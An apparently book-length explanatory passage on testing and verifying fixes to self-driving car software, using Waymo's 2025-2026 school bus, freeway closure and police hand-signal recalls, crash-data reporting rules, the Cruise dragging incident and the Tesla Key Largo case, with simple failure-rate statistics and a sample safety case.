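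A map change can mark a ramp as closed for tonight before any car's camera detects the cones. Engineers check the change against the road, and it goes out of date as soon as the crew moves the cones.

Finally, a company can narrow the operational design domain, which leaves the fault in place but keeps cars away from the situations that bring it out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that, on April 20, 2026, detected flood water it might not be able to cross on a road with a 40 mph limit, and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May. Engineers can test a limit like this by checking whether it would have been in force during past floods, but it would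 not help with a flood that nobody predicted.

### Why a change can do harm elsewhere

Retraining a network to fix its behavior in some scenes can change its behavior in others, because it uses the same weights for both. Suppose a company's cars keep getting stuck behind utility trucks parked with amber lights flashing, so engineers add thousands of examples of people driving around such trucks. Training could fit these examples by making the network respond less to all flashing lights, which would also make the cars less cautious around school buses. If the training data contains few buses, the average error will probably still go down. Developers can mix old examples in with the new ones or keep most of the weights fixed, but old examples help preserve the cars' behavior only in the situations they cover.

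A change to one part of the software can also cause trouble in a part that nobody touched. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the filing for its school bus recall, describes an example. Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The software had done this for some time without the fault appearing. Then a release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

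An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the planner moves the car out of a bus's way whenever the predictor gives at least a 50% chance that the bus is trying to pull out. For a bus that was loading children, the old predictor gave 40%, and the new one gives 55%. The car now drives past the children, even though the planner hasn't changed and the new predictor may be more accurate on average. The filing does not specify whether Waymo retrained a network or rewrote some code, but either could have this effect.

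### Testing before and during release

Engineers usually start by running the new software on recordings of the failure. In the school bus case, this can show that the new version plans to stay stopped at the point where the old one drove off, but engineers need a simulator to see what would happen next.

Passing the original cases is fairly weak evidence that a fix has worked, so engineers also vary the scene. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the incident in Atlanta that prompted its first school bus investigation. A Waymo came out of a side street, passed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. Passing a test in which the car waits in the oncoming lane might not show whether it would still make that turn.

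Regression tests come next, and they need a suitable definition of success. The faulty August release could have passed a test that only required the car to stop for a bus, because the fault affected cars that stopped and then set off again. The test has to continue until the bus pulls in its stop arm, which may take a minute or more. The tests also need enough scenes. If a change makes the car fail in one stopped-bus scene out of 1,000, a set of 100 such scenes has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure (1 − 0.999^100). A simulator can supply thousands more, but their usefulness depends on how realistic its buses and drivers are.

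In a staged release, a company gives the new software to a few cars first and then to more. Ideally it compares updated cars with the others in the same city during the same weeks, so that both have the same weather, traffic and school timetable. This works well for common problems like hard braking, but badly for a failure that happens 1.5 times a week across a whole city. If a tenth of the cars had the update, they would have one such failure about every seven weeks at the old rate, so they would need to go 20 weeks without one to rule that rate out with 95% confidence. The company would probably have moved on to another release by then.

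### Waymo's school bus repair

Waymo dates the first known case to September 22, 2025, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The company's own monitoring found the case, and in October engineers investigating a rise in such events found that the system prioritized getting out of a priority vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. On October 30 a safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and after validation Waymo rolled it out in stages between November 5 and November 17. The release also included other improvements around school buses, so even a perfect record afterwards wouldn't have shown which change was responsible.

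The school district in Austin had meanwhile recorded 19 violations. Its lawyers wrote to Waymo on November 20, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They complained that five of the violations came after Waymo had assured the district, in a letter of November 5, that updates were in place. In one of those five, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

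The complaint about speed is better supported than the complaint that the updates weren't working. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, all 19 violations happened between August 19 and November 14. The five late violations therefore happened during the staged release, and some or all of those cars may still have had the old software. NHTSA has asked Waymo which version each car was running, which is the information needed to settle this.

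A violation on December 1 is much harder to explain away, because every affected car had been running the update for two weeks by then. The district said the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the Waymo passed it, according to a statement quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*.

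Four days later Waymo announced that it would file a recall and said that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this respect, according to Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. That could be true. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts illegal passes of the district's buses at just over 7,000 a year. At the district's rate of 1.5 a week, Waymo's cars would account for about 54 in a 36-week school year, or 0.8% of the total. So even at the old rate, they would have done better than human drivers if they made up more than 0.8% of the traffic that meets stopped buses. Neither Waymo's recall filing nor the district's letter gives that share. Even if Waymo's cars are better than human drivers, they could still have the fault that the update was supposed to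 remove.

In early December the district also provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for testing, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transportation, said that there were two or three more violations afterwards. A session like that seems well suited to recording how different buses' lights look. But the fault Waymo had described occurred only when the car concluded that it was in another vehicle's way, which might never happen in a parking lot.

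Some evidence also suggests that the stated cause didn't account for every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on November 14, but the district had counted 19 violations by that day. Hafezizadeh said that some of the cars hadn't stopped before approaching the bus, whereas the filing describes cars that were stopped or stopping and then went on. The discrepancies may arise partly because the district, Waymo and NHTSA seem to count in different ways. But a second failure mode would also explain the discrepancies, and the fix for the first might not have corrected the second.

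### What two quiet weeks prove

Suppose violations in Austin happen at random, at an average of 1.5 a week. The expected number in w weeks is 1.5w, and the chance of having none is e^(−1.5w). For two weeks, that chance is e^(−3), or about 5%. This is the 3/m rule for rare events again, with weeks in place of miles.

After two weeks without a recurrence, Waymo could reasonably have claimed that something had improved, but not that the fault was gone, because a fix that only halved the failure rate would produce the same result 22% of the time.

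| Quiet school weeks | Chance if the rate is still 1.5 a week | Chance if the fix halved the rate | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 47% | 3.0 a week |
| 2 | 5% | 22% | 1.5 a week |
| 4 | 0.2% | 5% | 0.75 a week |
| 10 | Under 0.001% | 0.06% | 0.3 a week |
| 20 | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% | 0.15 a week |

To show that a fix had removed at least 90% of the violations, developers would need 20 weeks without a violation, which is more than half a school year.

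Only school weeks test the fix, because buses don't stop for children during the holidays. The two weeks between the end of Waymo's rollout and the violation on December 1 included Thanksgiving. If Austin's schools closed for that whole week, the update had been tested for only one week, and a week without violations wouldn't be surprising even if the update had done nothing.

Holidays can also distort a longer comparison. The district's total had reached 24 by mid-January, including five violations in the roughly eight weeks after the rollout. Over eight full school weeks, the old rate predicts 12 violations, with only a 2% chance of five or fewer, so a count of five would suggest that the update had helped. But if the schools closed for Thanksgiving week and for two weeks at Christmas, only five school weeks remain. The old rate then predicts 7.5 violations, and the chance of five or fewer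 rises to 24%. This count therefore isn't enough to tell whether the update helped, though it may well have.

Reports also arrive late. The district's lawyers learned of three more violations between November 18 and 20, although the last one on video was from November 14. The count for the most recent week will therefore tend to be too low.

Even a school week is only a rough substitute for the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars encounter. If Waymo doubled its fleet in Austin and violations stayed at 1.5 a week, each car would be committing half as many. If it stopped serving some streets in the mornings, the count would fall even if the driving hadn't improved. In December 2025 NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. Investigators could use that number to calculate a failure rate per encounter, which would be a much better test of the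 fix.

Waymo could have avoided relying on such counts by keeping its cars off the road when school buses were running. The district had asked it to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the problem was solved, but according to Hafezizadeh, the company disagreed. With floods, Waymo narrowed its operating limits the same day. Doing the same for school buses would have meant giving up rush-hour service, but it would have prevented most violations while engineers tested the fix.

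### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

One of the later violations had a different cause from the one in the recall. Waymo's cars can request remote assistance, which is advice from a person elsewhere who does not steer the car. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an incident on January 12, 2026, on a wide street in Austin.

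At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty oncoming Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

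The November update had changed how the system weighs getting out of the way against staying still for a bus. In this case the car had stopped correctly and sent a sensible query to an assistant, so the update could have worked as Waymo intended without preventing the violation. It is a little worrying that the car needed help despite strobing lights in clear daylight, but the query would have done no harm if the answer had been right. The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't explain why the assistant answered "No". The picture may have been poor, or the four cars that had already driven past may have made it look as though the bus had finished loading.

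Tests of the software alone could easily miss this failure, because if the test always supplies the correct answer, the car will always stay put. Engineers also need to test the software with wrong answers, late answers and no answer, and to measure how often assistants make mistakes. If cars asked this question 100 times a week and assistants were wrong 1% of the time, this cause alone would produce about one violation a week.

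A wrong "No" is also far more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it can send the car past children crossing the road rather than delay it for perhaps a minute. Developers could require two assistants to agree before the car moves, although two people looking at the same bad picture will often make the same mistake. Alternatively, the car could stay stopped for as long as its own cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answers.

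### NHTSA's inquiry and Waymo's reply

NHTSA opened an inquiry on November 6, 2026, to find out whether the school bus remedy was adequate and to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The agency is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

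The update could have greatly reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. By Waymo's account, the fault caused trouble for about eight weeks before the rollout ended. If NHTSA counted incidents up to November 2026, its count covered more than 30 school weeks after that. If, for example, there were 20 incidents before and 30 after, 60% would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to less than 1.

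Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March 2026, The Straits Times reports. April to early November contains about 20 school weeks, excluding the summer holidays. The old Austin rate would have produced about 30 violations in that time, so if Waymo's statement is accurate, something has clearly changed. By the 3/m rule, the rate in Austin is now probably below 0.15 a week, a tenth of what it was.

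This inference assumes that violations lead to citations. In Austin they probably do, because the district has put cameras on all 519 of its buses. In other cities a car may pass a bus without anyone recording it, and even the first case Waymo found, in September 2025, led to no citation. A count of illegal passes from Waymo's own logs would be more convincing. If the cars have improved since March, much of the improvement should be credited to changes Waymo made after November 2025, which would fit NHTSA's suspicion that the original remedy was not enough.

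### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway closures shows the difference between fixing some incidents and fixing a failure mode. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 incidents. On April 11 and April 19, 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction.

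Waymo attributes the May incidents to the system giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Better perception would help if the system failed to recognise the zone, but not if it recognised the zone and entered anyway to avoid another hazard. The priority problem resembles the school bus fault, in which a reasonable aim (not blocking other vehicles) overrode a more important one. Engineers who had noticed the similarity could have looked for other pairs of aims that might conflict.

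In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade said that during one of the May incidents the car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, with police in the distance. The June remedy improved the car's recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, slowed the car when it might be in one, and improved its response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more ability to help. It began installing the software on June 16, began to resume freeway driving on June 25, and had updated every affected car by June 29.

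Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the new recall documents that the failures returned, with eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. None caused a collision or an injury. On November 10, a Waymo briefly drove on the shoulder to try to get past police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock. California then banned Waymo from its freeways, calling the repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide.

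If the incident on or after October 1 was really the first since the cars returned to freeways, they had gone about 14 weeks without one. How long a quiet period has to last to mean much depends on how the earlier incidents are counted. There were thirteen between April 11 and May 18, or about 2.5 a week, and at that rate little more than a week without incidents would look significant. But they happened on only three dates, and when seven cars drive into the same kind of closure on the same day, they are repeating one fault. Counting each date as one event gives a rate of about 0.6 a week, so the quiet period would have to last over five weeks, which is still well short of 14.

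Fourteen weeks without a failure passes this stricter test, yet the failures came back. The test assumes that the cars keep meeting the same kinds of closure with the same software, and either may have changed by October. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo attributed the autumn incidents to "unusual circumstances". That may be true, and the June remedy may work for the layouts that prompted it. But almost any new incident will differ from the old ones in some way, so a company that defines a failure mode after seeing the incidents can nearly always conclude that its last fix worked. Its conclusion would be more convincing if it had written down beforehand which incidents would count against the fix. "Driving into a closed freeway lane" would be a sensible definition, and the June remedy failed by that standard.

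At the end of November, Waymo still had no final remedy for closed lanes, so its only protection was to keep its cars off freeways. That should prevent almost all of these incidents, but it provides no evidence about how the cars would behave if they went back. To get that evidence, Waymo could replay all 24 incidents and test variations of them in simulation and on a closed course. It could then return to freeways with human drivers on board before sending out a small number of cars without them.

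### An officer hidden by traffic

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, for cars that mishandled police officers' hand signals. This time it had already completed an update. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash that led to the recall. On May 8, 2026, an officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo began sending out updates in mid-September and finished on November 6.

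The car seems to have dropped the officer's instruction when it lost sight of the officer. Uber's software had a similar fault in Tempe, where it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions because its label for her had changed. The obvious fix is for the car to remember the instruction until the officer waves it on. The car also needs a way to stop waiting, because the officer may leave while hidden behind a truck, and a car that waits forever could block an ambulance.

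Engineers can test this repair more directly than the freeway one because they can describe the trigger precisely. They can replay the May 8 approach, then hide the officer in simulation for two seconds, ten seconds or a minute, with and without a vehicle coming from behind the obstruction. They can also have the officer leave and check that the car eventually moves or asks for help. Freeway closures are harder to cover because crews arrange cones, signs and vehicles in so many ways.

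Counting crashes on the road would be of little use here. The recall followed one known collision, and if such crashes happened about once a year across the fleet, developers would need three years without another to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. The completed update means only that every car has the new software. Evidence that the software works has to come almost entirely from staged scenes, and Waymo gave no results from them in its statements about the recall.

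## What can outsiders learn after a crash?

After the Tempe crash, Uber gave investigators its logs and replayed the sensor data for them. Most people who want to understand a crash start with much less information. Victims, their lawyers and researchers may see only a short public report, and even regulators often first hear about a crash from the company whose car was involved.

### What a car records

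Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. The long-standing US minimum is five seconds of speed, throttle and braking data before the crash, at two readings a second, plus information such as seat belt and airbag status. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule extending this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second in future models. Manufacturers must ensure that a tool for reading the data is commercially available. Federal law treats the data as the property of the car's owner, so other people generally need the owner's consent or a court order to access it.

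This recorder doesn't store camera images or what the driving software detected. It may not even save data from a collision with a pedestrian. NHTSA's standard requires it to save data when an airbag deploys or when the car's speed changes by 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, and hitting a child barely slows a two-tonne car.

An automated driving system can keep a much fuller driving log. It may include raw sensor data, detected objects with their labels and predicted paths, the planner's chosen path, braking and steering commands, the software version, and messages to and from remote assistance. For driver-assistance systems, investigators also need the human's steering, pedal use and responses to warnings.

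A car produces too much of this data to upload all of it, so it may send a short extract after a crash and keep the rest until someone retrieves it or newer data overwrites it. California requires companies to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision and to keep it for three years. The company designs the file format, so outsiders who obtain a log may need the company's help to read it.

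| Record | Who can usually get it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public crash report | Anyone | That a crash happened and how serious it was | Whether the company's account is complete |
| Event data recorder | The owner, or others with consent or a court order | Speed, braking and throttle just before impact | What the software detected |
| Video from outside the car | The camera's owner, police | Who moved where | What the software concluded |
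| Full driving log | The company, or regulators and courts that demand it | What the system detected, predicted and planned | Why a network produced those outputs |
| Log plus the original software | Usually only the company | Whether changing the scene changes the decision | How training produced that behaviour |

The NTSB has long wanted better access to data from cars with automated systems. Fortune (2018) reported that the board had asked for this data to be standard and "readily available", and that NHTSA was working on a standard with industry groups.

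### What companies have to report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes on public roads if an automated driving system or driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A company can't leave out a crash just because its software switched off a second earlier. The order took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

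Companies have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, if an airbag deploys, or if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable person. The five-day deadline also applies to crashes involving automated driving systems if a vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious crashes monthly, but only if they involve automated driving systems and either the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the company's car hit something. An unverified allegation, such as a lawsuit or news story, is enough to start the reporting period. A late, incomplete or false report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

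NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written narrative of the crash. These items are among the most useful for understanding a failure. The order also covers only physical impacts, so it did not require Waymo to report that its cars had illegally passed school buses.

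In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged while planning to make it a permanent regulation. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains why the agency rejected requests to add mileage, near misses and independent verification. The agency regards the order as an "early-warning mechanism" and can ask for more detail when it investigates. It expects about 9,100 new crash reports a year and argues that verifying them would delay important information.

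That is a good argument against checking every report before a company files it, but auditing a random sample afterwards wouldn't delay anything. NHTSA does compare the reports with police reports, news stories and complaints. This should help it find unreported crashes, but it is less likely to reveal that a report left out a fact only the car recorded.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, left out such a fact in October 2023. On the night of October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then drove on with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

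Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and published their findings in January 2024. Exponent found that the car had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, so the software pulled the car over out of traffic, which would often be sensible after a scrape with another vehicle. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs the whole time, and perception briefly detected them, but the system did not classify or track them. The car stopped because its wheels were turning unevenly, without having recognised that someone was underneath.

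Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a crash like this. It estimated that without the change, a similar failure could cause a serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had covered only about 5 million driverless miles, so their earlier record could easily have shown no sign of the fault.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on October 3. Employees played the video at those meetings but didn't mention that the car had moved again. Quinn Emanuel found that connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video clearly. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles obtained the full video ten days after the meetings and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

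Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive them. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. It also paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty.

The current reporting form might not prevent a similar omission. It has a field for what the car was doing before the crash, but a company would probably describe anything the car did afterwards in the narrative, which it can ask NHTSA to withhold from the public. NHTSA would still see the narrative, but would need the video or the log to discover that the company had left something out.

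### The missing snapshot in Key Largo

The investigators Cruise hired had the data, but in a lawsuit over a 2019 Tesla crash in Florida, the victims' lawyers had to recover the data from that crash themselves.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Electrek, the car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

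The car had saved a "collision snapshot", which ITC.ua's *Hacker recovers Tesla's data cache from fatal 2019 crash* describes as a record of Autopilot's state at the time of the collision. Tesla said it couldn't find the data. The plaintiffs' lawyers turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who recovers data from damaged Teslas. He worked from a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's memory. A file marked for deletion usually stays in memory until the computer reuses the space, so a copy of the whole memory can still contain it.

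Within minutes, the hacker found key data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash, according to a Washington Post account quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025). Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its own servers all along, according to Pixel Envy. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything.

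Both sides thought the data helped them. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had been steering and had detected the obstacle ahead, but hadn't urgently warned McGee to take over. Tesla argued that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and that he had failed to react. In PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, Smith calls the snapshot "an amazingly helpful piece of information".

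These accounts can both be true. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The recovered data could help establish what McGee and the software had each done, but not how much warning a driver deserves or whether Tesla's marketing had encouraged him to trust Autopilot too much. The marketing mattered a good deal, and WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by defence lawyers, warns that companies risk punitive damages when their marketing seems to overpromise.

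Records of the driver's inputs are more decisive in disputes about who was controlling the car. After a Tesla crashed into a home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

The Key Largo verdict still stands, but Tesla's appeal is pending. A federal judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The plaintiffs told the appeals court that the jury had heard enough evidence both of defects and of misleading claims about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M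 Fatal Crash Verdict*).

### Would a human have hit the child harder?

A Waymo hit a nine-year-old in Santa Monica in January 2026, and the company contacted NHTSA the same day. The basic facts of the collision are public, but outsiders mainly have trouble checking Waymo's comparison of its car with a human driver. The car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo said its "peer-reviewed model" showed that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026).

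The model was probably NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) introduces research on how quickly such a driver responds when a crash is imminent. NIEON is based on the idea that a driver reacts as events become surprising, and it estimates when a good driver would respond to a danger, such as a child coming out from behind an SUV.

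A rough calculation can test whether 14 mph is plausible. The distance a car needs to slow from speed v₀ to speed v₁ is

s = (v₀² − v₁²)/2a

where a is its deceleration. Suppose both the Waymo and the human brake at a steady 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.6 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.3 metres. The human would therefore start braking 2.3 metres later, which is about 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. A computer could easily be that much faster than an attentive person. By the same calculation, a human who reacted half a second later than the Waymo would have hit the child without slowing at all, so the model may even be generous to the human.

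This comparison's main weakness is that it seems to start both drivers at 17 mph. NHTSA is investigating whether that was too fast beside a line of cars at school drop-off time. A human driving at 12 mph when the child appeared, and reacting as late as the driver in the calculation, would have almost stopped before reaching her. She might also have got out of the way. According to the NTSB, she was crossing from the car's left and the impact was near its front-right headlight, so she had nearly cleared the front of the car.

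ReD, or Reference Driver, a model Waymo announced in June (Waymo, 2026), could address this. It simulates a driver who updates beliefs about what other people will do and then chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. It can also simulate a driver who anticipates a danger and slows down before anything has gone wrong. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier model that ReD builds on, which Waymo developed with researchers at Delft University of Technology. A useful test would be to start the simulation further back, before the car reached the queue, and see what speed the simulated driver chooses.

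Outsiders can get the research code for non-commercial use, but to reconstruct the scene they would also need to know when the child first became visible, how fast she was moving and what the SUV hid. Waymo's statement doesn't include these details. Peer review can support the method, but reviewers assessed the earlier papers before the crash, so they couldn't have checked the simulation of it.

Some broader evidence suggests that Waymo's system reacts better than the NIEON model. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) simulated reconstructed fatal crashes in which another road user created the danger. Waymo's system had a lower risk of serious injury than NIEON in every simulated event. But the researchers work for Waymo, and they tested how well the system responds to a danger, so their result does not settle whether it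 should have approached the child more slowly.

Outsiders have also disagreed with Waymo about the speed limit. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier, because it was travelling at 17 mph and had just left a 15-mph zone. This doesn't follow from the public figures. The zone ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the crash. If the car braked over the last 3.6 metres, it could have gone from 15 to 17 mph in the other 8.6 metres with a gentle acceleration of about 0.7 m/s². It had recently turned left from a stop sign, so it may well have been accelerating. A log of its speed would show whether it broke the limit in the zone.

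The public crash report doesn't settle it. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of Waymo's filing, lists the speed as 6 mph, which seems to be the speed at impact. NHTSA also asked Waymo how it maps school zones and determines the speed limit in them. The text of the public copy of Waymo's reply has no answer under that question, presumably because Waymo asked NHTSA to keep it confidential.

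### The case for confidentiality

Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, and a full driving log could reveal how a company's sensors perform, which objects its detector struggles with and how its planner balances caution against progress. A short account of a crash reveals much less. Waymo's narrative of the Santa Monica crash is public, apart from details such as the date and street names, and it is hard to see what a rival could copy from it. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports objects that companies can withhold narratives that would help researchers and the public understand how a crash happened.

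Privacy is a better reason to withhold raw video. The cameras may have recorded the child's face, her family's car and other pupils, and none of these people agreed to appear in a public database. Companies could often leave out the video and still publish the important measurements. For the Santa Monica crash, a table of the car's speed and the child's position ten times a second would let outsiders check much of the 14-mph claim without showing anyone's face. People who already knew about the crash could still identify her, but they would learn little new about her from the table.

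Detailed failure data can also be a security risk. If a log showed that a particular arrangement of cones or lights made a car stop or swerve, someone could deliberately recreate that arrangement. This could justify delaying publication while the company fixes the fault, or sharing the details only with investigators. But it doesn't justify withholding the software version or a plain description of what the car did.

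Regulators can also see information without making all of it public. NHTSA can demand confidential information in an investigation, and a court can order a company to give data to the other side under restrictions. Both depend on the company preserving the data and handing it over. In the Key Largo case, the plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's account because they had the car's computer. People injured by a driverless taxi usually don't have access to its computer, because the company owns the car and takes it away.

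### What a complete log may not explain

Suppose investigators get the complete Santa Monica log and learn that a neural network in the planner chose 17 mph beside the queue. The network might ignore queues of stopped cars, or it might not slow down enough for them. Both explanations fit the log, but they suggest different repairs.

Investigators could test whether the queue affected the planner's speed by running the same software on the scene with the queue edited out. If the planner still chooses 17 mph, the queue probably had no effect. If it chooses 22 mph, it had slowed down for the queue, but perhaps not enough. The log alone can't show this because it only records what happened with the queue there.

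The Cruise log shows that the software labelled the collision a side impact, but engineers may need to vary the impact in simulation to find out why.

Such tests require the exact software that was in the car, including the network's weights, and the company may have replaced it across its fleet within weeks. If the company keeps a copy, engineers can also recalculate the network's internal activity from the recorded sensor data, so the car doesn't need to store that activity.

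A company may reasonably refuse to publish its model's weights, but it could run tests that outside investigators choose and give them the results. The investigators would need to know that the company had tested the version that was driving when the car crashed. They could start by asking it to replay the unedited recording of the crash, then comparing the outputs with those in the log. For this check to work, they would need to get a copy of the log before the company ran the test.

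## What must a company show before its cars may drive?

Before a driverless car goes on the road, its maker has to address crashes that haven't happened yet. Makers increasingly do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the new United Nations rules, contrasts this approach with setting one performance figure that every vehicle has to reach.

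### A safety case for pedestrians at night

Suppose a company wants to run taxis at night on lit city streets, at up to 35 mph. One claim in its safety case is that the car will stop for any pedestrian in its path who is in plain view from 40 metres away. The argument might have four steps:

1. With half a second to react and steady braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 25 metres to stop from 35 mph.
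2. Perception detects pedestrians at night from at least 40 metres, which leaves 15 metres to spare.
3. The planner brakes for anyone who is in the car's path or about to enter it.
4. The car doesn't drive in heavy rain, when the second step may be false.

Each step needs its own evidence. Braking tests on a track can support the first step, and closed-loop simulation can support the third. For the second, the company might have recorded 3,000 night-time encounters without a late detection. By the 3/m rule, the true rate could still be as high as one late detection in 1,000 encounters, so the company shouldn't claim a lower rate.

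Where the company collected its evidence also matters. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British vehicle testing company HORIBA MIRA, says that tests in Greenwich and Coventry alone would not justify approving a system for a route in Milton Keynes.

In a good safety case, the company also states what findings would defeat its claim. Here, one could be that the system regularly fails to detect some kind of pedestrian until they are less than 25 metres away. Suppose only 15 of the 3,000 encounters involved someone pushing a bicycle. Engineers then stage 200 more, and the system detects the person late in 20 of them, sometimes from only 15 metres, which defeats the claim. The original test could easily have missed the problem, because with a 10% failure rate there is about a one in five chance of seeing no failures in 15 encounters.

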